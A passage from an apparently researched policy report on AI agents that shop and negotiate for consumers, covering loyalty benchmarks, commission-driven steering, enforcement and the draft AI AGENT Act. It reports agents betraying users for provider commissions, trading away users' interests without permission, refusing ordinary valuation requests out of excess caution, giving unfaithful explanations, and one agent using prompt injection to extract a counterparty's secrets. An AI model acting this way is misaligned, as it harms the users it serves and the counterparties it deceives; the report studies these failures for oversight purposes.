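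Extra instructions didn't help much. When Liu gave one model a checklist of fiduciary duties to go through before each action, it obeyed far fewer hidden instructions, but its success rate stayed at 30 percent. Under a stricter prompt to treat the other side as an adversarial stranger, the model revealed fewer secrets, but it reached agreement in only 26 percent of negotiations, down from 59 percent, and its success rate fell to 23 percent.

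The results probably understate what the best commercial agents can do. Liu tested no model with more than 120 billion parameters, switched off reasoning in the models that allowed it, and set two others to low reasoning effort. The counterparties also followed scripts, so they couldn't respond as flexibly as a person or a strong model.

The benchmark's most important omission for the counterparty is that its headline score ignores whether an agent lied to the other side. Liu designed a test for false claims but reported no results from it, and the benchmark did not test whether a seller's agent would volunteer a hidden defect. If Ethan's agent had falsely told the hospital that he had no savings and then settled within his limits, the negotiation could have counted as a faithful success. A benchmark for both loyalty and honesty would have to penalise an agent for that lie as well as for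 revealing Ethan's limit.

### When one side has a better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real people and goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a $100 budget. Their agents then bargained on Slack without asking for approval. In the market whose deals people actually carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

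One buyer's agent said it had "up to $100" to spend on a bicycle. Liu's scripted counterparty would have charged $100, but the seller's agent asked for $75 and settled for $65. This is only one deal, and everyone started with a $100 budget, but it fits Liu's remark that language models don't always exploit what they know.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

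The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other. When they compared the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers from one company trading mostly cheap items, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

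The choice of model mattered in other experiments too. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes simulations in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees' agents traded books, found that the model affected the results more than the instructions did. According to Colliander, ruthless instructions improved an agent's result by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus improved it by six times as much. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone could take one home. An agent that did this without its user's permission would be disloyal, even though it helped the other participants.

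Greater skill doesn't normally create a duty to disclose. The law bases such duties on facts and relationships, so an experienced car dealer doesn't have to warn a customer that he is good at haggling. In Project Deal, Opus and Haiku worked from the same interviews, so Opus had no hidden facts about the folding bike to disclose. It could have announced which model it was, but that would have helped only counterparties who knew what difference the model made and had a better one available.

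Courts sometimes intervene when a stronger party knowingly exploits another's serious weakness. In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), an elderly couple with limited English guaranteed their son's business debts without understanding the terms. The bank knew enough to realise they needed help, and Australia's High Court set the guarantee aside. By analogy, a court might object if an agent recognised that the person it was dealing with was confused and pressed its advantage. An ordinary difference in ability between two models would hardly be enough.

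Tricking the other side's agent is deception, not bargaining skill. Colliander reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and that one agent tried to extract private information with a prompt injection, an instruction disguised as part of an ordinary message. A person who posed as a compliance officer to get the same information would be lying, and it shouldn't matter that only software read the lie. England's Fraud Act 2006 already covers false representations made to machines. Such tricks may also be unnecessary, since warm and empathetic agents did better than cold and ruthless ones in Vaccaro's study.

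The user with the weaker agent most needs to know about a gap in skill, and their own provider is best placed to tell them. Anthropic made both models in Project Deal and could measure the difference between them. A provider that sells a cheap tier and an expensive one could do the same. If using the cheap tier added $2.45 to the cost of each purchase, ten purchases a month would cost a user an extra $24.50, more than a $20 subscription. The $2.45 figure comes from haggling over second-hand goods, so it wouldn't apply to shops with fixed prices, but a provider could calculate its own.

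The Project Swap researchers also compared AI agents with human ones, as Colliander explains. American stockbrokers must look for the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, as well as a test of whether the agent has understood its client. In their experiment, each agent ranked ten books after a five-minute chat with its user. Anthropic found that the agents' rankings agreed with their users' on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

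### One agent for both sides

The conflict between loyalty and candour comes partly from having an agent on each side. *Redesigning Disclosure Norms for AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations* (Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion, 2026) proposes a single AI intermediary that takes in both sides' private information and works out the best contract terms. It addresses commercial bargaining, where each side withholds facts to protect its position and both often end up with an inefficient contract. For example, a factory might not need its parts until March, while its supplier could deliver in February only by paying overtime. If neither reveals this, they may agree on February, and the supplier will pay for unnecessary overtime.

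Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion propose dividing information into layers. Some data would go only to the AI, which would use it to design the contract. Other facts would reach the counterparty only after the deal was complete, so that nobody could enter negotiations, learn a secret and walk away with it. Traditional disclosure before the contract would remain where necessary. They want the law to encourage parties to use such AI intermediaries rather than disclose directly.

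Some indirect evidence supports having one agent serve everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated groups that shared resources such as a budget or a food order. In all four environments, groups did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served them all. But these groups needed to coordinate, whereas a buyer and a seller are dividing money between them.

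That difference gives each side a reason to mislead the intermediary. Suppose a seller would accept $6,000, a buyer would pay $7,000, and the intermediary sets the price halfway between the limits they report. If both report honestly, the price is $6,500. If the seller claims a limit of $6,800, the price rises to $6,900. But if the buyer also exaggerates and claims a limit of $6,600, the intermediary sees no room for a deal, and both lose a sale that would have suited them. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy when the buyer and seller have private valuations and are free to walk away.

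An intermediary with access to email could check some facts itself, which would weaken the incentive to lie about them. It could find a garage's report on a gearbox much more reliably than it could discover the most a person would pay. The proposal therefore looks more promising for facts about the goods than for reservation prices.

The rule on serving two principals is a more serious legal obstacle. A provider that was the legal agent of both sides would face the same conflict between confidentiality and disclosure as the solicitors in *Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood*. Section 8.06 of the *Restatement* offers a partial solution, because a principal can indicate that it doesn't wish to know certain facts. A buyer and a seller could agree in advance that neither would learn the other's limit, but a buyer is much less likely to agree not to be told about a defect such as a broken gearbox.

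Florida real estate law offers a practical model. It forbids estate agents to act as full agents for both sides, but allows a *transaction broker*, who helps both without being fully loyal to either. The broker must keep secret that a seller would accept less or that a buyer would pay more, but must disclose known facts that materially affect a home's value and that the buyer can't readily observe. An AI intermediary could follow the same rules, as long as its users understood that it wasn't on their side alone.

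Under that rule, an intermediary in Case B would tell the buyer about the gearbox before the sale. Setting the price at $6,500 and explaining why afterwards wouldn't be enough. The buyer would have paid the right amount, but someone who needs a reliable car for work might not want this one at any price.

The provider would also have to be neutral. If it earned a commission from sellers, it could set prices $100 too high in every sale. Neither the buyer nor the seller could easily detect this, because neither would know the other's limit.

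## Proving and punishing a breach

A legal duty changes how a provider behaves only if breaking it is likely to cost more than it earns. Under any of the three standards, someone has to notice the breach, get evidence, trace the choice to the provider and find a court or tribunal that will hear the claim, and in Case A a user would have to do all this with $25 at stake.

### The steps of a claim

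Most users would never try to prove a breach. The agent in Case A bought the right item within the budget, and a user who later sees it elsewhere for $425 will probably assume that the price has dropped. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits alone could hold providers to account, because steering is designed to be invisible to users and usually costs each of them little.

To prove a breach, a user would need the list of offers the agent found, the instructions in its system prompt and the provider's contract with the seller. American courts can order a company to hand over such records, but usually only after the user has set out a plausible claim. A claim of fraud also needs details that the user can hardly know without the records. The provider may have deleted its logs, since companies generally have to preserve evidence only once they can foresee a lawsuit. European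 data protection law lets people request their personal data, but that wouldn't normally include a provider's contract with a seller. Fiduciary law gives principals more access to records, since section 8.12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires an agent to keep accounts of the money it receives and pays out for the principal, and to show them to the principal.

The user may also have to show that the agent passed over a better offer. Online prices can change several times a day, so a screenshot from the following week proves little. A log with the time and price of each offer would settle the question if the goods were identical. If the offers were for different hotels, the provider could still argue that the more expensive one was better.

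It is even harder to show that the provider was behind the choice. The agent might have paid $450 because the cheaper shop's page failed to load, because it misread a price, or because the seller it chose appeared in the top row. Cheong and colleagues explain that without internal logs or prompts, outsiders can hardly tell whether a harmful output reflects poor testing, a risk the company knowingly took, or a deliberate trade-off.

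Under a fiduciary duty, the user could skip most of these steps, because proof of a commission taken without consent is enough. That is probably the best practical argument for fiduciary duties, although someone still has to discover the commission.

Lawmakers could make other claims easier too. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof when the defendant controls the evidence, so the provider in Case A would have to explain why its agent chose the more expensive seller. They cite the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets courts presume a defect in some cases, such as when a company withholds evidence. But the directive wouldn't cover a user who overpaid, because it is limited to injuries, damaged property and lost data.

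Even a user with good evidence of a breach may have no worthwhile way to pursue a claim. Many American consumer contracts require private arbitration and forbid class actions, in which one lawsuit covers everyone affected. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that the company had advertised as free, and the US Supreme Court held that they had to arbitrate individually. Judge Posner had remarked in an earlier case that almost nobody would sue over $30.

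These arbitration clauses sometimes backfire. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with some 5,000 couriers one by one, which meant more than $9 million in fees. Some countries also restrict the clauses, which in Britain don't bind consumers with claims of £5,000 or less. Nor do arbitration clauses bind public agencies such as the US FTC, which never signed the contract.

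Liability caps matter less for a single purchase. Anthropic's cap is never below $100, so it would not limit recovery of the $25 loss in Case A. It could limit recovery for a user whose agent had overpaid by $25 on each of fifty purchases, a total of $1,250, though many American courts refuse to apply such caps to fraud.

### What a breach costs the provider

Suppose the provider in Case A earns $20 from each breach and gets caught 1 percent of the time. Over a hundred breaches it earns $2,000 and pays one penalty, so the penalty has to reach $2,000 before the provider even breaks even. In general:

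penalty needed = gain from one breach ÷ chance of getting caught

The usual remedies for a single purchase fall far short of this.

| Penalty for each proven breach | Average cost per breach if 1% come to light | Share that must come to light to cancel the $20 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Disgorgement of the commission: $20 | $0.20 | 100% |
| Damages for the user's loss: $25 | $0.25 | 80% |
| Both: $45 | $0.45 | 44% |
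| A fixed sum of $500 | $5 | 4% |
| A penalty of $2,000 | $20 | 1% |
| A public fine of $50,000 | $500 | 0.04% |

Disgorgement takes away only the profit, so the provider is no worse off for having tried, even if every breach is discovered. Damages deter slightly more in this case, but only because the user lost $5 more than the provider gained. The $500 in the table is the amount American law sets for an illegal robocall, which also causes a small loss that is hard to measure. A similar sum for secret commissions would make individual claims more attractive, but it still wouldn't deter a provider that expected to get away with 99 breaches out of 100.

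A penalty of $2,000 would be 80 times the user's loss. American courts occasionally award punitive damages on this reasoning. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), a motel had knowingly rented out rooms with bedbugs. The jury gave each of two guests $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Judge Posner upheld the awards, partly because a wrongdoer who often escapes punishment should pay more when he is caught. The Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, but it has left room for higher ratios when the loss is small or hard to detect.

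Public fines can easily be large enough to deter breaches. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation in some cases, but generally not for a company's first breach of Section 5 of the FTC Act. Unless the conduct also breaks a more specific rule, the agency usually has to obtain an order against the company and then show that the company violated it. A provider that invents a new way of steering users might therefore pay little the first time. Britain's competition regulator, by contrast, can fine a company for a first breach of consumer law.

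The 1 percent figure also assumes that breaches are discovered one at a time. An AI agent may make a million purchases under the same instruction, so a single leaked system prompt could expose them all. Deterrence then depends on the chance that anyone uncovers the practice and on whether the penalty covers every purchase. To settle the case over its robo-adviser, Schwab gave up about $52 million in gains and interest and paid a $135 million penalty, for a total of 3.6 times the amount it gave back. A company facing the same terms would still profit on average if its chance of getting caught were below 28 percent, ignoring legal fees and damage to its reputation.

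If courts imposed $2,000 penalties for honest mistakes, providers might stop their agents from buying anything without several rounds of approval. Large penalties therefore make sense only where there is good evidence that the provider steered its users.

### Why the usual controls on agents fall short

People who hire human agents can sue them, but they also offer them a share of the proceeds, check their work and dismiss anyone they catch cheating. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses the economics of delegation and agency law to argue that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all be ineffective for software that operates at unprecedented speed and scale and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

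A broker who keeps 5 percent of the price has a reason to get a good one, whereas software gains nothing from a bonus. A manager can read ten deals a day, but not ten thousand. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable or when the agent should report back.

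Providers respond to financial incentives, which answers part of Kolt's argument. A fine can persuade a provider to change its system prompt or turn down commissions. Fines work less well when the provider doesn't know why its agent favours a seller, because it can't just find the instruction responsible and delete it.

Kolt proposes three principles, *inclusivity*, *visibility* and *liability*, and thinks they need new technical and legal infrastructure. Inclusivity concerns agents' effects on people other than the user. Visibility means being able to see which agents are operating and what they are doing, and liability means settling who pays when they cause harm. Visibility would help the user in Case A most, because no liability rule is of use to someone who doesn't know about the commission.

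### Logs as evidence

Providers already keep logs, but Cheong and colleagues say that providers design these logs for debugging and that they fall well short of what a legal dispute requires. They want records of which company shaped the system at each stage, of any provider instruction that overrode the user's, and of conflicts between the provider's incentives and the user's goals.

For Case A, a useful log would record every offer with its price and time, the instructions then in force, and whether the software that ranked the offers had any information about commissions. The last item could help an honest provider. If the software never received that information, and nobody used it in training, the commission probably didn't influence the choice.

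The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments by Miles Turpin and others in which the correct answers in a model's worked examples always appeared in the same position. This pattern biased the model's later answers, but in its step-by-step reasoning the model gave different, plausible-sounding reasons and never mentioned the pattern. Similarly, an agent that paid $450 might cite faster delivery when a line about preferred sellers had changed its choice.

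Another weakness of logs is that the provider writes and stores them. One solution would be to send the user a copy at the time of purchase, so that later changes could be detected. The copy could include the rejected offers without revealing the provider's contracts, which a regulator could inspect separately.

### Testing with and without a commission

A log records a single purchase, but a tester can find out whether a commission influences an agent in general by running the same task many times and changing only the commission.

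Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases in which the more expensive of two sellers pays a commission, and 1,000 otherwise identical purchases in which neither does. It picks the more expensive seller 300 times with the commission and 50 times without it. Page errors and misread prices should be about equally common in both groups, so the commission explains roughly 250 of the 300 choices. The test can't show whether any particular user's purchase was one of the 250, but a regulator could still act on it because it shows the overall effect of the provider's practice.

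Only the provider can easily run this test. Outside testers can't switch the commission off. They can compare sellers that pay it with sellers that don't, but this is less reliable because the sellers that pay may also deliver faster. To run the test, they would need the provider's cooperation or a law that lets them demand it.

Rare steering is difficult to detect from outside. If an agent steered 2 percent of purchases, a magazine that had ten agents buy the same item would have only an 18 percent chance of seeing it even once. It would need 149 purchases to raise that chance to 95 percent. Even then, one overpriced purchase wouldn't prove intent.

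Cheong and colleagues want independent testing so that providers can't choose tests that make them look good. Some groups are working on this but haven't agreed on what form the results should take. Participants in Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* differed over whether loyalty should have three tiers or a yes-or-no standard. In a related project, *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to test agents in simulated settings and have a language model judge them.

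Language models are cheap and fairly accurate judges of an agent's behavior. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), which tests how well agents guard their users' information, four people rated 120 examples. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.93 for how faithfully the agent behaved and 0.78 for how much it leaked, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Using a different model as the judge changed the agents' scores but not their ranking. A language model may therefore be good enough to compare two agents, but whether an agent reaches a fixed pass mark could depend on which model is the judge.

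### The loyalty tests that exist

Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (April 2026) proposes that a provider promise specific conduct in a contract, such as disclosing payments from sellers, and that a tester check whether the agent's behaviour matches. Greenwood calls this approach *Observable Contractual Loyalty*. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide first whether the provider is a fiduciary.

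The test has 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and 7 about businesses. The agent receives a sample contract listing its duties and a file listing the user's permissions, including a $200 limit per purchase and two approved shops, Apple and Amazon. Seven simple programs then check its reply against particular duties, and a language model judges whether the whole reply matches what a loyal agent should have done.

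Greenwood ran the test on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer replies and all 7 business replies. In all 47 scenarios, the agent also passed a check based on section 10(b) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. This American model law may let people undo an electronic purchase if they had no chance to correct a mistake. The check looks for a phrase such as "Would you like me to proceed?", and even a reply that refuses to buy anything can pass it.

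In all seven failures, the agent was too cautious. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that valuations were outside its authority. It also wouldn't recommend a restaurant, apparently because it took the list of approved shops as a limit on everything it could do. This much caution makes an agent unlikely to betray its user, but also of little use for selling a car.

The important scenarios for Case A are those in which a seller pays the provider. Only three of the 47 gave the relevant program anything to check, and the agent passed all three. An agent that gave in to commissions half the time would still pass three such tests one time in eight. In one of the three, the agent was supposed to disclose its provider's links to sellers when recommending a television, but it passed without clearly doing so. An earlier version of the program also counted scenarios with no sign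 of a commission as passes. Greenwood corrected this and reported the change.

Greenwood's agent was instructed to be loyal, whereas the models in Wu and colleagues' flight experiments were instructed to favour sponsors. Greenwood's results show that a model can follow a loyal provider's instructions in short exchanges, but not whether a provider gives such instructions. Greenwood didn't test long conversations or deliberate attempts to trick the agent, and describes the scenarios as too selective to represent ordinary use.

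Another benchmark, PrincipalBench, from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), covers conversations with a counterparty. Each of its 75 items gives the agent a task, some private facts and limits, and an opponent. The agent does each item first without instructions about loyalty, then with them, and then with an added label showing who will read its message. Many items are ordinary requests, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything. The researchers wrote 25 of the items after they had finished training their own models, which kept those models from learning the answers. Other developers could still train on the items, which are now public.

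*SocialReasoning-Bench*, published by Microsoft Research in May 2026, scores AI agents separately on results and care as they arrange meetings or haggle over a product. The first score is the share of the available gain the agent wins, and the second is how often its steps match those of a sensible negotiator. Nearly every haggling session ended in a deal, but often at close to the worst possible price. GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor result in 95 percent of these sessions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually took sensible steps, but still got poor results about 90 percent of the time. Telling the agents to push for the best outcome helped somewhat.

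No one was paying these agents' provider a commission. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) attributes similar failures to general habits of language models, such as conceding too readily and preferring any agreement to none. If a user shows a court only that the agent got a terrible price, that is therefore very weak evidence of disloyalty. Liu's negotiation benchmark has the same limit, since it identifies what the agent did wrong but not whether anyone wanted the agent to do it.

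### What this means for the choice of rules

A good test can show how an agent behaves under known conditions and, if the tester varies the commission, whether money changes that behaviour, but it can't show why the agent made a particular choice or how it behaves outside tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test and cut emissions until it ended. A provider could similarly switch off commissions for accounts that looked like an auditor's. Checking a random sample of real users' receipts would make this much harder, because the provider couldn't tell in advance which purchases the auditor would see.

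These limits favour specific rules over open standards. To decide whether a provider "acted in the user's best interests" or "dealt fairly", a court has to judge the quality of a choice and often the reasons for it. An auditor can enforce a ban on undisclosed commissions by checking the provider's accounts, and can check the log to see whether the approval prompt showed the cheapest identical offer, as a rule might require. Greenwood likewise says that tests can score compliance with a promise to disclose payments, but not with a promise to act in good faith.

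But specific rules are easier to get around. If the law banned commissions on sales, a seller could pay the provider a flat monthly fee instead, or sell it computing power at a discount. Lawmakers are also unlikely to foresee every tactic, such as asking leading questions about headphones. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes what legal scholars call the "loyalty two-step", which combines a general duty of loyalty with narrower rules for particular settings. The narrower rules set firmer limits on the software and can deal with problems that are hard to solve through training. An auditor could then handle most cases by checking accounts and logs, and a court would need the general duty only when a provider had found a way around the rules.

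## What lawmakers and regulators have proposed

The most detailed American proposal for consumer agents is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. It combines a general ban on disloyalty with narrower rules on data, records and registration. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. Warner's office writes in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) that agents would act "with a duty of loyalty to their user".

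The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine mentions no substantive changes from the June draft in its summary of the introduced bill. The summary matches the draft on users' right to appoint agents, the agents' duties, certification and penalties, so the draft's wording is a good guide to the bill.

### Access to platforms and registration

The draft would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint an agent to shop, manage content and change settings there "on the same terms as a user". A platform would count as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. That would include Amazon and Facebook but exclude most individual shops.

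Platforms don't always welcome other companies' agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, a start-up whose AI browser shopped on Amazon for its users, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. The draft would require large platforms to maintain an interface for registered agents and offer access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A platform could charge an agent that checked a price thousands of times an hour, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk. If it turned an agent away for security reasons, it would have to report the refusal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and give the agent's provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal to the FTC.

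A platform with its own agent would have to give competing agents equivalent access. A shopper who distrusts Alexa could then use another company's agent to search Amazon and compare the results. The law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the platform's own agent would have duties too, so Amazon would have to make sure Alexa acted in the shopper's interests.

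Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use these interfaces. The FTC could let them start by attesting to their own compliance, and either the FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate them. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules. Anyone who runs an agent for themselves would also count as a provider, so a hobbyist with a downloaded model would apparently have to register before using it on Amazon.

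Many current agents use a browser and the user's own login, so they don't need a special interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft bill doesn't address these agents. This could be a serious gap, because its duties apply to a "custodial user agent", defined as software that a user has authorised to deal with a large platform in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. A provider that wanted to avoid the duties could keep its agent in the browser and argue that it didn't fit the definition, and this argument would be stronger if the agent were less transparent. It would be simpler to apply the duties to any agent that buys, sells or negotiates for a consumer.

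### The duties to the user

The draft gives each covered agent six duties:

1. Take reasonable steps to keep the user's data private and secure.
2. Don't act in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
3. Collect, use and share the user's data only as the delegated task reasonably requires, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or another secondary commercial purpose.
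4. Act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position.
5. Keep real-time records of actions taken for the user and provide them on request, apart from any the user has asked it to delete.
6. Don't pass the user's authority to another company or its AI system without the user's express, specific and revocable authorisation.

The second duty covers Case A because the purchase hurt the user and few people would reasonably expect an agent to buy the more expensive of two identical items.

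The ban covers conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent", but the agent is software and gains nothing from a commission. The FTC would presumably treat a benefit to the provider as a benefit to the agent, but it would be safer to name the provider in the ban. A separate clause requires providers to take reasonable measures to ensure their agents comply, and makes them answerable for a "pattern or practice" of violations. A million purchases under the same instruction would clearly be a pattern.

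The duty of care would apply even if nobody intended harm or disloyalty. In Liu's simulated negotiations, one agent gave a passport number in response to a fake compliance check, which an ordinarily prudent person wouldn't do. The FTC could therefore object to a provider whose agents often fell for such tricks.

The duty to keep records is of limited help because it covers only agents' actions. In Case A, the agent could arguably comply by recording that it bought the item for $450 at 3:15, without recording the $425 offer or the commission, which the user also needs to see. The draft asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to identify or write standards for auditable records, but these also concern agents' actions. Either NIST or the FTC could improve the rule by requiring agents to record the offers they reject.

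The limit on delegating authority could apply to developers as well as deployers. Suppose a start-up runs an AI travel agent on a model it rents from a large developer. If sending the user's request to that model counts as delegating authority to another company's AI system, the start-up would need the user's specific permission, and the developer would owe the user the same duties as the start-up. A developer that had trained the model to favour certain hotels could then be liable. But the draft is unclear on whether renting a model counts as delegation or as using a tool.

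### Certification and fines

The FTC could recognise independent bodies to certify agents. A tribunal would presume that a certified provider had complied with the duties unless the FTC showed otherwise (a *rebuttable presumption*).

A single provider or platform couldn't own or control a certifier, or supply most of its revenue. But the certifier could still get all its revenue from the companies it certifies. If five providers each paid 20 percent of its budget, it would qualify but have little reason to upset any of them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. A test can easily miss steering that happens rarely, so a presumption this valuable ought to require access to the provider's accounts and random samples of real purchases.

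The penalties are much stronger than those for an ordinary breach of the FTC Act. A violation would count as breaking an FTC rule, so the agency could seek civil penalties for a first violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unlawful. The FTC would also count each affected user as a separate violation. At roughly $50,000 per violation, the theoretical maximum for a provider that steered a million people would be $50 billion.

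A court would be unlikely to award that much, since judges must consider factors such as the company's culpability and ability to pay. But even $100 per user would come to $100 million, five times the $20 million the provider earned in commissions. The FTC could also use its existing powers over rule violations to seek refunds for users.

Users couldn't sue under the draft, but they could complain to the FTC, which would decide whether to act. They could still bring claims under state law, because the draft would override state laws only where they were inconsistent with it. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes another bill in Warner's July package that would let people sue if someone used their likeness in AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but the release mentions no such right for users of AI agents.

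### What the bill leaves out

None of the draft's six duties expressly requires a provider to tell users about conflicts of interest, such as payments from a seller, though Warner's office says agents must act "transparently". A user could ask for the agent's records and still learn nothing about a contract in the provider's files. The FTC might add a disclosure requirement when it writes regulations to implement the law. Its proposed policy statement of July 2026 would already treat some undisclosed steering as deception, but a future FTC could drop that policy more easily than a statutory duty.

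Counterparties would get very little protection. Platforms could check that an agent was registered and that its user had authorised it, and could refuse agents that repeatedly helped with fraud. But an agent that sold a car through Facebook would have no duty to tell the buyer that the gearbox was faulty, or even that the buyer was talking to software.

The draft might discourage disclosure. In Case B, telling the buyer about the gearbox would cost the user about $2,500, which looks like a reasonably foreseeable harm. An agent designed to avoid that harm would keep quiet unless the user told it to speak. But in a state where the law required disclosure, silence could expose the user to a lawsuit, which is also a foreseeable harm. Lawmakers could avoid this conflict by adding that an agent doesn't breach its duty to the user when it makes a disclosure the law requires.

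The bill also doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than they expected. The user, the hotel, the booking platform or the provider could bear the loss. The firm adds that the bill doesn't address when an agent's actions legally bind its user.

The draft would set up a group of federal agencies to study fraud, misuse and honest mistakes by agents. The group would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government, so it wouldn't necessarily consider harm to individuals, such as the person with the hotel bill.

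Other proposals in Congress are mostly about more dramatic harms. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, planned a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. His plan followed several incidents in which companies' AI models had hacked into outside systems. At a hearing on these attacks, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for developers, which would make them pay for certain harms even if they had been careful. That would help people when an agent shuts down their hospital or bank. If the rule also applied to shopping, a developer could have to pay whenever an agent booked a disappointing hotel, so Congress would need to define the harms it covered.

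### Whether users should be able to consent

Unlike ordinary fiduciary law, the draft wouldn't let users consent to a conflict of interest. They couldn't waive or limit any of the duties it imposes through a contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent".

The main argument for this rule is that consent given on a screen often means little. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, more than half the people who saw "Sponsored" labels still picked a promoted book. A court might refuse to enforce a vague clause about commissions, but only after a user sued. Under the draft, the provider in Case A couldn't defend the purchase by showing that the user had tapped "Approve".

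A strict ban would also rule out some arrangements that suit users. Suppose an agent is free to use but favours sellers that pay commissions, and as a result its users pay 2 percent more on average. Someone who spends $300 a month would pay an extra $6, much less than a $20 subscription. A well-informed person could sensibly accept that arrangement.

This person wouldn't lose much under the draft, however, because it lets providers charge their users. The company could charge an open fee of 2 percent on each purchase instead of taking commissions. The user would pay the same $6, and commissions would no longer give the agent a reason to favor one seller over another. A worry that an open fee would put people off is hardly a reason to let the company charge them less visibly.

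The ban on waivers works less well for the rule against foreseeable harm. A user who is moving abroad may want to sell a car by Friday for $1,000 less than it would fetch in a month. Read literally, the draft would forbid the agent from making this sale, even with the user's consent, because the loss is foreseeable. A court would probably find that a quick sale served the user's interests as a whole. Still, the draft would be better if it said that users can accept losses for their own reasons, and banned waivers only of the rules on the provider's self-dealing and use of data.

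In one respect the draft is weaker than fiduciary law, since it doesn't ban commissions outright. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, another document from Warner's office, explains that providers could show contextual advertising, which doesn't depend on tracking people. They could potentially also earn money from affiliate links, if they didn't put their own interests ahead of the user's. If $450 had been the lowest price anywhere, the provider in Case A could probably have kept its $20 without telling the user, whereas Section 8.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* would have required it to hand the money over. The draft's ban on self-dealing would also be harder to enforce, because the FTC would have to show that the user was worse off, not just that there was a secret commission.

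The better rule would therefore combine the two approaches. Providers would have to disclose every commission and get specific consent to it, but even with consent they could not choose a worse deal for the user in order to earn one. In Case A, the provider would have to disclose the $20 and could not make the purchase, whatever the user had clicked. For hotels, where it is hard to say which deal is worse, users would rely mainly on the disclosure and consent requirements for protection.

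### Objections from Goodman and industry

Goodman supports the draft's aims but doubts that anyone can yet do what it requires. A model's written reasoning isn't a trustworthy account of how it reached a decision, so there are no reliable records of what an agent did and *why*. When several agents deal with one another, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to any of them. Even a cooperative provider might not be able to fully control its agents.

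She also points out that a shopper's interests are hard to specify. People care about price and quality, but also about status, ethics and appearance, and these preferences can conflict, so an agent may have to guess. If it picks an expensive jacket from a brand that its provider owns, a court may be unable to tell whether it made a reasonable mistake about the user's taste or favoured its provider.

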